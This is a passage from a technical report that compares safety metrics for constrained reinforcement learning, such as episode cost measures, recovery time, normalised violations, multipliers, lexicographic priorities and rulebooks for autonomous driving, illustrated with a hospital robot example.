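| Hopping robot, speed limit (limit 25), TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 15.1 |
| Hopping robot, speed limit, SAC-LB | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 369.3 |

On Circle2D, CPO and WCSAC have the same cost rate, but WCSAC's worst rollouts contain much longer unsafe runs, so Eckel and colleagues conclude that CPO explores more safely. On the circle task, SAC-Lagrangian is unsafe about twice as often as TRPO-Lagrangian but has a lower EMCC in every part of training. They treat both cases as evidence that cost rate is too simple a measure of safety.

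The first case shows convincingly that cost rate leaves something out, but the second is a much weaker reason to prefer EMCC. SAC-Lagrangian's shorter unsafe runs may have made each violation less serious, but it was still unsafe for a third of all training steps and ended with a cost seven times the limit.

TRPO-Lagrangian's results on Circle2D show that EMCC can be misleading by itself. On levels 1 to 3, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC in the last two thirds of training because it had stopped exploring and was driving straight through the forbidden area. On level 3, its final policy took the shortest forbidden route and incurred a cost of 9 in a 50-step episode, which exceeds the limit of 5 and matches an EMCC of about 0.18. Eckel and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve.

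The algorithms are also hard to compare because their rollouts differ in size. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian collected 10 episodes per rollout, or 20 on the circle task, while the other three algorithms collected one. The highest of 10 or 20 values tends to be higher than a single value. Suppose that 1% of episodes have an unsafe run lasting half the episode, and the rest have no unsafe steps. With one episode per rollout, the worst tenth of rollouts has an expected average of about 0.05. With ten episodes per rollout, it is about 0.48, even though the agent behaves the same way.

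This makes CPO's lower score on Circle2D more impressive, since CPO had the larger rollouts. But it could explain some of the difference on the circle task, where TRPO-Lagrangian had 20 episodes per rollout and SAC-Lagrangian had one. A fair comparison would group the same number of episodes for each algorithm.

Dividing by episode length also has a drawback when episodes can end early, as they do when the hopping robot falls. In the first third of training, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower average episode cost than SAC-LB, but its episodes were much shorter. Eckel and colleagues consider EMCC the fairer comparison because it corrects for length, and conclude that SAC-LB explored more safely in this period. But a robot that speeds for 17 steps and falls at step 20 scores 0.85, while one that speeds for 760 of 1,000 steps scores 0.76. Which is worse depends on whether the danger comes from the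 proportion of time spent speeding or the total time.

EMCC helps to show when the longest violations happen. For CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, it usually fell during training, which suggests that the most dangerous exploration came early. Exceptions included the easiest Circle2D task, where EMCC ended slightly higher than it began for both algorithms. The other three algorithms showed no clear trend.

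### How often training goes over the limit and how soon it recovers

Belouadah and colleagues measure how often an algorithm violates its cost limit and how long it takes to recover. They compute both measures over *epochs*, rounds of training in which the algorithm collects episodes and then updates its policy. An epoch is unsafe if its average episode cost is over the limit. *Violation frequency* is the share of epochs that are unsafe, excluding the first 30% of training. *Time to safety* is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the average cost is back within the limit. A third measure, *reward preservation*, is how well the policy maintains its return while it recovers.

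Time to safety distinguishes the alternating run from the run with the bad start. If each period of violation in the alternating run lasts one epoch, that run always recovers after one epoch, while the other takes 50. The run with the bad start would look better on violation frequency over the last 70 epochs, because it is over the limit in 20 of them, compared with 35 for the alternating run.

Leaving out the first 30% of training makes sense for studying whether an algorithm is stable once it has learned the basics. But this omission makes the measure unsuitable for judging total harm, because an algorithm could spend that period at ten times its limit and still have a violation frequency of zero. Like other yes-or-no counts, the measure also ignores how far the algorithm exceeds the limit.

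Like the mean excess among violating episodes, mean time to safety has the weakness that extra small violations can improve it. A run with one violation lasting 50 epochs has a mean of 50. Adding four violations of one epoch each lowers the mean to 10.8. A violation still going on when training ends has no recovery time, but leaving such violations out would favour the algorithms that recover worst.

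Belouadah and colleagues developed CSPO to recover from constraint violations faster. Whenever the policy is over its limit, CSPO adds a correction to the usual penalty. The correction is smaller when the cost is more sensitive to changes in the policy's parameters, because a large change could then overshoot and lose reward.

They compared CSPO with 11 other algorithms on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks and report that it consistently combined a low violation frequency with fast recovery, although it did not always have the shortest mean time to safety. To investigate, they separated the violations where the cost was least sensitive from those where it was most sensitive. These are CSPO's mean recovery times in epochs:

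| Simulated robot | Least sensitive | Most sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3.63 | 5.25 |
| Humanoid | 2.33 | 6.17 |
| HalfCheetah | 4.19 | 7.45 |

Recovery took longer where the cost was more sensitive, as intended. Reward preservation stayed between 0.99 and 1.04 in all six cases, so the policies lost almost no return while they recovered. A slower recovery can therefore be deliberate, and may be a good choice if the excess is small. If the excess is large, the hospital would probably give up some reward to end the violation sooner.

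### Peak violation when the environment changes

An agent that keeps learning after deployment never reaches a final policy, and a change in its surroundings can make a safe policy unsafe. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, studies this with a simulated car that merges onto a motorway while the traffic changes. Denser traffic, faster cars or more aggressive drivers can make the same action more dangerous than before. He uses three measures:

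- *peak risk*, the highest share of unsafe steps in any stretch of 1,000 steps
- *early violation*, the share of unsafe steps in the first 1,000 steps after a change, averaged over all changes
- *tail violation*, the same share between 3,000 and 5,000 steps after a change.

Peak risk is a *rolling* measure, because the stretch of 1,000 steps moves along the training record one step at a time. The peak depends heavily on the length of the stretch. It is 100% for any agent that ever does something unsafe if the stretch is a single step, and it equals the cost rate if the stretch is the whole run. With stretches of ten episodes, the invented run with the bad start has a peak of 10%, while the alternating and steady runs both have 5%. A stretch of one episode would distinguish the alternating run from the steady one.

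Tomashevskiy's method predicts whether the traffic is about to change by more than the agent can safely adapt to. It can respond by adding a penalty to the reward, by replacing dangerous actions with safer ones (a *shield*), or both. These are the average results over ten seeds:

| Version | Early violation | Peak risk | Tail violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither response | 6.9% | 8.4% | 7.0% |
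| Penalty only | 5.6% | 4.2% | 6.0% |
| Shield only | 5.1% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Both | 4.4% | 5.4% | 4.0% |

Using both responses gave the lowest early violation, but the shield alone gave the lowest peak risk and tail violation. Tomashevskiy interprets the lower early violation as a benefit of the combined version just after a change. The evidence for that is weak because the combined version and the shield alone have overlapping confidence intervals for early violation.

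A bigger problem is that the traffic in this experiment changed too often. It had a 50% chance of changing at every step, so about 500 more changes occurred in the 1,000 steps after each one. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the figures do not measure recovery from an isolated change. Doing so would require changes spaced further apart than the recovery period.

The peak figures also conflict with the stated definitions. Early violation is an average over stretches of 1,000 steps, and peak risk is the maximum over all such stretches, so the peak can't be lower than the average. But it is lower in two rows of the table, at 4.2% against an average of 5.6% for the penalty alone and 3.4% against 5.1% for the shield alone. Unless the two measures come from different parts of the record, at least one figure in each row must be wrong, and the ranking by peak risk is unreliable.

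## How tolerances rank the constraints

The measures described so far deal with one constraint at a time, but most robots have several. The hospital robot might have to keep its distance from people, stay under a speed limit and avoid scraping the walls. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues propose a separate count for each constraint, kept together as a list, or *vector*:

violation vector = (Σ c₁, Σ c₂, …, Σ c_K)

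Here K is the number of constraints, and each sum is the total cost for one constraint over all steps. A vector of (2, 0, 7) would mean two steps too close to people, none over the speed limit and seven scraping a wall. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues consider it essential to track the whole vector, both during training and afterwards, to understand how a policy behaves, though they accept that a single total gives a good overall summary.

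### One count per constraint

In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) built this idea into the Real-World RL suite, a set of simulated tasks. Each of its four robots has between three and five named yes-or-no constraints. In the simplest task, a cart moves along a track to swing a pole upright. One constraint keeps the cart within part of the track, another limits its acceleration, and a third limits how fast the pole rotates when it is nearly balanced. The researchers trained an agent that ignored the constraints and counted how often it violated each one. The cart broke different constraints at different points in the swing, which a single total would have hidden.

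A *safety coefficient* between 0 and 1 adjusts how hard the constraints are to satisfy, with 0 the hardest. It changes what counts as a violation, for example by narrowing the permitted part of the track, whereas a tolerance changes how many violations are acceptable. The same behaviour can therefore produce more violations with a coefficient of 0.2 than with a coefficient of 1. The adjustable limit in CRAX changes the tolerance, but Tomilin and colleagues also present it as a way to make a task easier or harder. Neither the coefficient nor the limit is meant to express how important a constraint is.

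Many experiments use only one cost. The 2020 paper *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, for instance, defines the problem with several costs and limits, then switches to a single cost that covers them all to simplify the notation. Suppose the hospital allows 5 steps too close to people and 20 steps scraping a wall. If an engineer merges these into one cost with a limit of 25, a policy that is too close to people for 25 steps and never touches a wall will comply, even though 25 is five times the original limit for people. A tester also can't recover the separate counts from the merged total to see which constraint the robot broke. A tester who keeps the separate counts can still add them up later.

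### Dividing each excess by its limit

A vector doesn't always show which of two policies is safer. In another invented example, two constraints have limits of 1 and 10. Policy P has expected costs of (2, 10) and policy Q has (1, 18), so P exceeds the first limit by 1 and Q exceeds the second by 8. Each policy is better on one constraint, so the tester has to decide how much excess on the second is as bad as one unit of excess on the first.

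One way to do this is to divide each excess by its limit and add the results:

V = Σ max(0, Cᵢ − dᵢ) / dᵢ

Here Cᵢ is the policy's expected cost for constraint i and dᵢ is the limit. Once a cost is over its limit, each further unit adds 1/dᵢ to V. With limits of 1 and 10, an extra unit adds 1 on the first constraint and 0.1 on the second, so one unit over the first limit adds as much to V as ten units over the second. Whoever sets the limits therefore also sets the relative weights of the constraints, perhaps without meaning to.

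| Measure | Limits | P | Q | Safer policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of excesses | 1 and 10 | 1 | 8 | P |
| Sum of excesses divided by limits | 1 and 10 | 1 | 0.8 | Q |
| Sum of excesses divided by limits | 1 and 8 | 1.25 | 1.25 | equal |
| Sum of excesses divided by limits | 1 and 5 | 2 | 2.6 | P |

Tightening the second limit from 10 to 5 reverses the order, although neither policy has changed. P's cost on the first constraint is one unit higher than Q's, which adds 1 to P's score. Q's cost on the second is eight units higher than P's, which adds 8/d₂ to Q's score if both policies are at or over that limit. The two scores are equal at d₂ = 8.

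The plain sum of excesses is no more neutral, because it depends on the units. Recording the second cost in tens of seconds instead of seconds reduces Q's excess to 0.8, and Q then scores better than P. Dividing by the limit avoids this problem because changing the units scales the cost and the limit equally. But it also assumes that exceeding the limit by 100% is equally bad for every constraint, which the arithmetic doesn't justify.

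This ranking of constraints follows from the formula, and the researchers who divide costs by limits do not claim it themselves. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which introduced a set of tasks for learning from recorded data, divides a policy's cost by the cost limit to make results easier to tell apart.

A closer published parallel is in *Human-Centric Active Perception for Autonomous Observation* (2020). It describes four scenarios in two ways, once with a weight for each cost and once with a limit for each cost. Where a cost has a weight of zero, its limit is 180. Where the same cost matters, its limit drops to 20 or 40. This supports the idea that people set tighter limits on the costs they care about more. The scenario in which all three costs matter is a harder test:

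| Cost | Limit | Weight in the paper | Weight if proportional to 1/limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Second | 20 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Third | 40 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

The last column has the same total as the paper's weights. The tightest limit goes with the heaviest weight, but the third cost has a heavier weight than the second despite its looser limit. The weights are also much closer together than one would expect from the limits. A limit can show whether a cost matters to someone, but it is a poor guide to how much that cost matters compared with others.

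### When a limit is a poor guide to importance

V does not distinguish between policies that meet every limit. Costs of (0, 0) and (1, 10) both give a score of zero, although most people would prefer the first. One alternative is to divide the whole cost, not just the excess, by its limit. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) does this for a single cost and calls a policy safe if the average ratio is at most 1. With several constraints, averaging these ratios can hide a violation. Under the same two limits, costs of (0, 19) give ratios of 0 and 1.9, which average 0.95 even though the second cost is almost twice its limit.

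Under V, a large violation of a loose constraint can also outweigh a small violation of a tight one. A policy with costs of (1, 21) scores 1.1, which is worse than P's score of 1. This may be reasonable if both costs are repair bills, but it is harder to defend if the first is contact with patients and the second is wear on the wheels. With an explicit priority order that put patient contact first, no amount of wheel wear could outweigh a violation of the contact constraint.

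A limit of zero makes the division impossible and also changes the kind of constraint. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that a zero limit prohibits every state and action with a cost, while a positive limit gives a soft constraint. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a positive limit on expected cost can permit states with a cost far above the limit if the policy rarely reaches them.

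Papers handle the zero case differently. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids it by defining the ratio only for positive limits. The offline benchmark adds a small constant ε to both parts of the ratio:

normalised cost = (C + ε) / (d + ε)

With a limit of zero, a cost of 1 gives a score of 11 if ε is 0.1, but only 2 if ε is 1. The apparent size of the violation thus depends on a constant that has nothing to do with safety. Still, the score is above 1 exactly when the cost is above the limit, whatever the value of ε.

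This isn't true of the version in *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), which subtracts a minimum cost from C, adds ε = 0.1 only to the limit, divides the first result by the second, and counts a policy as safe if the ratio is below 1. With a minimum and limit of zero, a cost of 0.05 gives 0.5, so the policy passes despite violating the constraint. With a minimum of 10 and a limit of 20, a policy with a cost of 25 also passes, at about 0.75. It would be safer to leave a zero-limit constraint out of the sum and report its violations separately.

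A limit may also be low because an event is rare rather than serious. Suppose the hospital robot passes people all day but meets a trolley of glassware only once in fifty trips. The engineer might set limits of 25 steps per trip too close to people and 0.1 too close to glassware because those numbers are achievable. V would then treat one extra step too close to glassware as equal to 250 extra steps too close to people. Limits chosen by first training an unconstrained policy, as in Roy and colleagues' example, have the same problem because they reflect how often costs normally occur.

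*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* notes that some limits also include a safety margin. An engineer who halves a limit to leave more room for error doubles that constraint's weight in V, even though slightly exceeding the new limit may be harmless.

Even when a tolerance expresses a preference, it may reflect the value of the task more than the seriousness of the violation. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) considers users who each want a different reward but share the same cost. Every user subtracts that cost from the reward at the same rate, yet the equivalent constrained problem can have a different limit for each user. An emergency ward might accept 25 steps too close to people and a records office only 5, even though both dislike each extra step equally, because fast delivery is worth more to the ward. The paper defines the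 users' shared idea of safety by the loosest limit, here 25, because all of them object to behaviour beyond it.

### Tolerances stated as probabilities

Tolerances are easier to compare when they have the same unit. Roy and colleagues use yes-or-no costs, so they can state the limits as shares of time. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2023) similarly treats a limit on the average of an undiscounted yes-or-no cost as a limit on probability. This is the probability that a randomly chosen step is unsafe, not that an episode contains an unsafe step.

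In the navigation task that Roy and colleagues used, the agent had to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay off forbidden terrain 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. The tolerances are therefore 10%, 1% and 1%. If a tester divides each violation rate by its tolerance, an extra percentage point of time on forbidden terrain counts ten times as much as an extra point looking away from the marker. That ranking is plausible, but forbidden terrain and running out of energy get equal weight only because both requirements are 99%, and a designer could easily choose 99% for both without thinking them equally serious.

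The result also depends on how the designer words the constraint. Suppose the agent should look at the marker at least 90% of the time but does so only 80% of the time. If the constraint is worded as a 10% limit on looking away, the agent exceeds it by 10 points, and dividing by 10 gives 1. If it is worded as a requirement to look 90% of the time, the shortfall is also 10 points, but dividing by 90 gives 0.11. The same violation then appears nine times smaller and could easily rank below a violation of another constraint. Testers can avoid this by always dividing by the permitted amount of the *unwanted* behaviour.

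### What the multipliers measure

Lagrangian training produces another set of weights by giving each constraint its own penalty weight λᵢ, or *multiplier*. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) describes the multiplier at the end of successful training as the trade-off between reward and cost.

Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more exact version. They show that the multiplier λᵢ is the slope of the best achievable return with respect to limit i, which is the extra return gained per unit when the designer relaxes that limit slightly. This gain shrinks or stays the same as the limit gets looser, as Boutilier and Lu found for budgets.

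The two routes from the start of the report make this concrete. Suppose the back corridor gives a return of 10 at no cost, and the short cut through the waiting room gives 30 at a cost of 100. With a limit of d, the robot can take the short cut with probability d/100, so its expected return is:

10 + (30 − 10) × d/100 = 10 + 0.2d

The multiplier is 0.2 for any limit between 0 and 100, and zero above 100, where the limit no longer affects the robot. The weight 1/d rises from 0.04 at a limit of 25 to 0.2 at a limit of 5. Tightening the limit between 100 and 0 therefore makes the constraint count for more in V without changing its multiplier.

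So a multiplier measures how much a constraint hinders the task, which may have little to do with danger. If none of the robot's routes pass through a laboratory full of hazardous chemicals, a ban on entering it doesn't reduce the return and has a multiplier of zero. A tester who weighted violations by their multipliers would then ignore the robot's entry into the laboratory. Multipliers also scale with the reward, so doubling every reward doubles them all but leaves their ratios unchanged.

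Multipliers can also be misleading before training has settled. Roy and colleagues warn that a constraint's multiplier can grow very large just because the agent takes a long time to discover how to satisfy the constraint. They rescale the weights for the task and all the constraints to add up to 1, which keeps policy updates from becoming too large.

The best use of a multiplier is to show the designer how much return a limit gives up. If the hospital learns that tightening the limit by one unit lowers return by 0.2, it can decide whether the limit is worth keeping. But a limit is not equivalent to a fixed penalty. If the hospital valued each avoided step near a person at 0.3, it would choose a limit of zero, and at 0.1 it would let the robot always take the short cut. A limit of 25 is consistent only with a value of exactly 0.2.

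### Stating preferences over relaxations

A designer can state directly how bad it would be to relax each limit, instead of inferring a constraint's importance from its limit. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro ask the user for a function h(r), the penalty for relaxing a limit by r. The algorithm then searches for the policy and the relaxation that together maximise the return minus the penalty. It stops relaxing the limit when relaxing it further would raise the penalty as much as the return. They call this point a *resilient equilibrium*, by analogy with ecosystems that adapt to disruption. *Resilient Constrained Learning* applies the same balance to constrained machine learning more generally.

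The hospital robot starts with a limit of 25, and relaxing it by r incurs a penalty of h(r) = 0.01r². The next unit of relaxation adds about 0.02r to the penalty and 0.2 to the return, so the two balance at r = 10 and the new limit is 35. The return rises from 15 to 17, with a penalty of 1. With a steeper penalty of 0.1r², the limit would rise by only 1.

With several constraints, the hospital could make the penalty rise quickly for getting too close to patients and slowly for scraping walls, even if both started with the same limit. It could then base the limits on what is normal on the wards and the penalties on the severity of each violation. Someone still has to choose the penalties, but they will know that they are deciding how serious each violation is.

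Özer and Wolfert (2026) make a stronger argument in *Preference-Based Constraint Handling for Multi-Objective Design-Decision Optimisation*, though for engineering design, not reinforcement learning. They separate hard constraints, which no preference can justify breaking, from negotiable limits. They argue that the physical size of an overrun is the wrong thing to trade off, because relaxing a negotiable limit is a judgement about how people value the result.

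Their example is a steel support frame with a negotiable budget of €110,000, a negotiable time limit of 10 days, and a hard safety requirement. They score cost and time on preference curves that fall from 100 at the best value to 40 at the limit, and to zero at the largest overrun allowed. The best design within both limits costs €92,000 and takes 8.8 days. A design that costs €55,000 and takes 11 days ranks first because it costs €37,000 less and is only one day over the time limit. A third design is €18,000 over budget but faster, and ranks last of the five they compare.

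The first design ranks best by V because it is the only one of these three with no excess. The €55,000 that the second design leaves unspent does not improve its V. That is a fair criticism of using V to choose a design, but it doesn't make V wrong as a measure of violation.

Özer and Wolfert even use a formula that is almost the same as V:

v = Σ αⱼ × max(0, hⱼ/sⱼ)

Here hⱼ is the amount by which a design breaks hard constraint j, sⱼ is a scale, and the weights αⱼ sum to 1. If each scale equals the corresponding limit and the weights are equal, v is V divided by the number of constraints. They use v only to steer the search towards designs that satisfy the hard constraints, and say it has no meaning as a preference. One of their reasons is that a recommendation can depend on whether the analyst measures overruns in absolute or relative terms, as happened with P and Q.

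Their objection is convincing when the limits came from habit, feasibility or the desired difficulty of a benchmark. It is weaker when the designer deliberately chose the limits to act as weights, because V would then represent a real preference. Their own method also depends on its settings. They use default weights in one example, and the preference score at a limit is 80 in one example and 40 in another. A hospital using either approach would need to check that the numbers reflect what its staff think.

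### Learning severity from ranked demonstrations

People may find it easier to recognise bad behaviour than to put a number on how bad it is. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) estimates the severity of constraints from recorded runs that a person has sorted into groups, such as good, bad and very bad. Its example is a self-driving car, for which hitting a pedestrian is far worse than hitting a tree branch.

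Their method assumes that each violation carries an unknown penalty. It starts from a standard model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring run A to run B is:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(βR_A) / (exp(βR_A) + exp(βR_B))

R is the average reward per step, including penalties, and β controls how reliably people prefer the better run. If βR is 2 higher for A than for B, the probability that people prefer A is 88%. The model uses only the order of the runs, so it can't easily distinguish a slightly worse run from a disastrous one.

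Papadimitriou and Brown therefore subtract a *margin* m from βR_A wherever A's exponential appears. With a margin of 2, the same gap gives a probability of only 50%, and the gap has to grow to 4 to bring it back to 88%. A larger margin between two groups thus pushes the estimated penalties further apart. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Pick one feature of the environment, such as being in a particular area.
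2. Change its estimated penalty slightly, or switch whether the feature counts as a constraint at all.
3. Calculate how well the new penalties explain the human ranking.
4. Keep a change that explains the ranking better, and sometimes keep one that explains it worse, so that the search doesn't get stuck.

In one test, a simulated point had to reach a goal while avoiding an orange area with a penalty of 10 and a red area with a penalty of 100. The algorithm knew the ordinary rewards but not the penalties. It received 60 runs in each of three groups (good, bad and very bad), and the results are averages over five seeds. Without margins between the groups, it correctly identified both areas as constraints, while an older method also penalized two harmless features. The estimated penalties became considerably more accurate when the researchers told the algorithm that the gap between the bad and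 very bad groups was about four times the gap between the good and bad ones.

The penalties don't depend on the limits. If the penalty were 100 for the first constraint and 10 for the second, P's total penalty would be 300 and Q's would be 280. Q would be safer, as it was with limits of 1 and 10, but tightening the second limit to 5 would no longer reverse the order.

The algorithm still relies heavily on the person's judgement, since it needs to know roughly how far apart the groups are as well as their order. Averaging the reward over each run can also make a serious violation look mild. One step in the red area lowers the average by 10 in a run of 10 steps, but by only 1 in a run of 100. If a person puts both runs in the very bad group because the robot entered the red area, the model has to fit the same judgement to two very different averages.

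## Explicit priority orders among constraints

A designer can also rank the constraints explicitly, rather than let the order follow from limits or weights. The hospital might rank keeping away from people first and not scraping walls second. Under this order, no reduction in scraping makes up for an extra step spent too close to a person.

*Lexicographic comparison* applies such an order the way a dictionary sorts words. The tester compares two policies on the first constraint, and the one with the lower cost is safer. Each later constraint matters only if the policies are equal on all the earlier ones. When the tester divided each excess by its limit, a policy with costs of (2, 10) came out slightly safer than one with (1, 21). Lexicographic comparison reverses that result because the second policy has the lower cost on the first constraint.

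A priority order can rank policies differently depending on whether the tester compares costs or excesses over the limits. Suppose the limits are 1 and 10, and the first constraint has priority. Comparing costs ranks a policy with costs (0, 19) above one with costs (1, 10), because 0 is less than 1. Comparing excesses reverses the ranking, because both policies meet the first limit but only the one with costs (1, 10) meets the second. It lets the lower-priority constraint influence the ranking whenever both policies meet the higher-priority limit.

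### Slack

Averages over many episodes are rarely exactly equal, so an exact comparison seldom reaches the constraints after the first one that both policies violate. A policy that averages 2.00 steps too close to people ranks above one that averages 2.01, no matter how much more it scrapes the walls. *Slack* is the loss on a higher-priority objective that the designer accepts to improve a lower-priority one.

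Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define it for rewards. For costs, their definition becomes:

1. Find the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve on the first constraint.
2. Keep every policy whose cost is within ε₁ of that value.
3. Among the policies that remain, find the lowest cost on the second constraint and keep those within ε₂ of it.
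4. Continue down the order.

Here ε₁ and ε₂ are the slacks. The return can also be an objective, usually ranked below the safety constraints. For example, the robot can choose between a back corridor (return 10, cost 0) and a crowded short cut (return 30, cost 100). If cost ranks first and the slack is zero, it always uses the corridor. With a slack of 25, it can take the short cut on one trip in four, as it could with a limit of 25.

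Slack and a limit give different results when the lowest achievable cost isn't zero. If the corridor gets busier and the lowest achievable cost rises to 40, no policy can meet a limit of 25, but a slack of 25 permits any expected cost up to 65. With slack, the designer doesn't need to know in advance how safe a policy can be, which Skalse and colleagues see as an advantage. But slack sets no absolute ceiling on cost, so a policy can stay within the slack in a ward where even the safest behaviour is dangerous.

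One of Skalse and colleagues' algorithms applies a tolerance τ to single decisions. In each state it keeps the actions whose predicted value on the first objective is within τ of the best, then narrows these down on the second objective. The losses can add up over an episode, but they prove that the eventual loss on the first objective is at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. For τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 10, a hundred times the tolerance. Guaranteeing an exactly lexicographic result requires a τ smaller than the smallest gap between the values of any two actions, which nobody knows beforehand. Their safety guarantees cover only the final policy, not the agent's behavior during training.

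### Treating small differences as ties

Treating two scores as tied whenever they are close is simpler, but it can produce a circular ranking. Suppose lower scores are better, rule 1 ranks above rule 2, and scores on rule 1 count as tied if they differ by less than 1.

| Option | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 3 |
| Y | 0.8 | 2 |
| Z | 1.6 | 1 |

- Y beats X, because they tie on rule 1 and Y is better on rule 2.
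- Z beats Y for the same reason.
- X beats Z, because they differ by 1.6 on rule 1 and X is better.

No option is best, so the winner depends on which pair a tester compares first. Starting with X against Y leaves Y, which then loses to Z. Starting with Y against Z leaves Z, which loses to X. Starting with X against Z leaves X, which loses to Y. This happens because X ties with Y and Y ties with Z, but X doesn't tie with Z.

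Slack avoids this because it compares every option with the same value, the best score on rule 1. That score is 0 here, so a slack of 1 keeps X and Y and rules out Z, even though Y and Z are only 0.8 apart. Y then wins on rule 2. The ranking can't go in a circle because each option either passes or fails, and the tester sorts those that pass by a single number.

The choice of reference value still matters. If the tester uses the best score among the options under test, removing X moves the reference to 0.8 and the cut-off to 1.8. Z then passes and beats Y, even though X was not the winner. Skalse and colleagues use the best value that any policy could achieve, which doesn't depend on which policies are tested. In practice, the tester usually has to estimate that value.

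### Rulebooks

A full priority order requires a decision about every pair of constraints, including pairs on which people have no settled view. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a more flexible format that they used for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. A *rule* is a function that gives each trajectory, which includes the movements of everyone around the car, a violation score of zero or more. A *rulebook* is a set of rules with a priority relation in which one rule can rank above another, rank equally with it, or be incomparable with it.

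Censi and colleagues design their violation scores for situations in which the car has to break a rule. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, they suggest the time spent above it, perhaps multiplied by the largest excess speed. For a collision with a person, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so that a car that can't avoid the collision still brakes. They treat no trajectory as infeasible, because the car still has to act when every option is bad.

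Under the rulebook, trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule on which x scores worse, x scores better on some higher-ranked rule. When the rules form a single line from top to bottom, this is lexicographic comparison. Otherwise, it may leave some pairs of trajectories unranked.

In one example, an obstacle is in a car's lane and the car has four possible paths. A score of 1 means a violation.

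| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Leaves the lane | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | second |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | third |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

The rule against being blocked by the obstacle ranks highest and the rule on path length lowest. The lane and distance rules lie in between and are incomparable. Every other path ranks above a, because the rule against being blocked outranks every rule on which a does better. Path c ranks above d because it is shorter. Path b is better than c on lane keeping but worse on distance, and no higher rule separates them, so the rulebook does not rank one above the other. If the designer ranks lane keeping above distance, the order from best to worst becomes b, c, d, a; if distance ranks above lane keeping, it becomes c, d, b, a.

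Censi and colleagues prove that this ranking has no cycles. Suppose x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, but x is worse than z on some rule. Then x must be worse than y on that rule, or y worse than z, so there is a higher rule where x beats y or y beats z. If x doesn't also beat z there, the same argument leads to a still higher rule. There are only finitely many rules, so the argument must end at one where x beats z. The proof relies on exact scores, so it fails in the X, Y and Z example, which treats unequal scores as equal.

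Three changes to a rulebook preserve every strict preference already in it. The designer can rank two rules that were incomparable, add a new rule below all the others, or merge two rules of equal rank into one score, such as a weighted sum. A regulator could therefore write a national rulebook and let a city add its own rules at the bottom. A new rule anywhere else might overturn an existing preference.

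### Scores for a moment, a pedestrian and a whole trip

In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) build on rulebooks but require that any two rules be comparable in priority. They give each rule three scores between 0 and 1. The *instantaneous* score covers one moment and one "instance", such as a particular pedestrian. The *instance* score combines that pedestrian's instantaneous scores over the trip, and the *total* score combines the instance scores of all the pedestrians.

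A longer paper from the same year, *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, has the formulas for keeping clear of pedestrians:

instantaneous score = max(0, (required distance − actual distance) / required distance at top speed)²

instance score = the highest instantaneous score during the trip

total score = √(average of the instance scores over all pedestrians)

The required distance grows with speed. Suppose it is 1 m plus 0.1 m for each metre per second, and the car's top speed is 30 m/s. At 10 m/s the car should keep 2 m away, but it passes a pedestrian at 1 m. The shortfall is 1 m and the required distance at top speed is 4 m, so the instantaneous score is (1/4)² = 0.0625. If the car gets no closer and there are no other pedestrians, the total is 0.25. With three more pedestrians, all at a safe distance, the total falls to 0.125, although the car passed the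 first one just as closely. The instance score is a peak, so it also doesn't reflect how long the car stayed too close.

Xiao and colleagues compare two trajectories by the highest-ranked rule that each one violates, and prefer the trajectory for which that rule ranks lower. If the ranks are equal, they prefer the trajectory with the smaller total score, using the largest score where several rules share that rank. The conference paper treats trajectories that are still tied as equivalent, while the longer paper compares them on lower-ranked rules. This makes little practical difference because, as they point out, continuous scores are almost never equal.

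They use the comparison as a pass/fail test. A trajectory fails if their software can find a better one. In one scenario, a car drives past a parked vehicle and two pedestrians while another car moves along the next lane. These are the total scores for the rules that either trajectory violated:

| Rule, highest priority first | Trajectory under test | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance from moving vehicles | 0.01 | 0 |
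| Staying in lane | 0.025 | 0.028 |
| Minimum speed | 0 | 0.742 |

The trajectory under test fails because of the 0.01 difference, even though the alternative is very slow. This result follows from the order, but many drivers would surely prefer the one that failed. Xiao and colleagues also worry that a trajectory would fail if the alternative were only slightly better on the same rule. They suggest giving such a trajectory a "provisional pass" that leads to further investigation. Treating such small differences as ties would be risky for the reason given above, but using a fixed threshold or allowing some slack from the best achievable score would avoid that risk.

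### Uncertain outcomes

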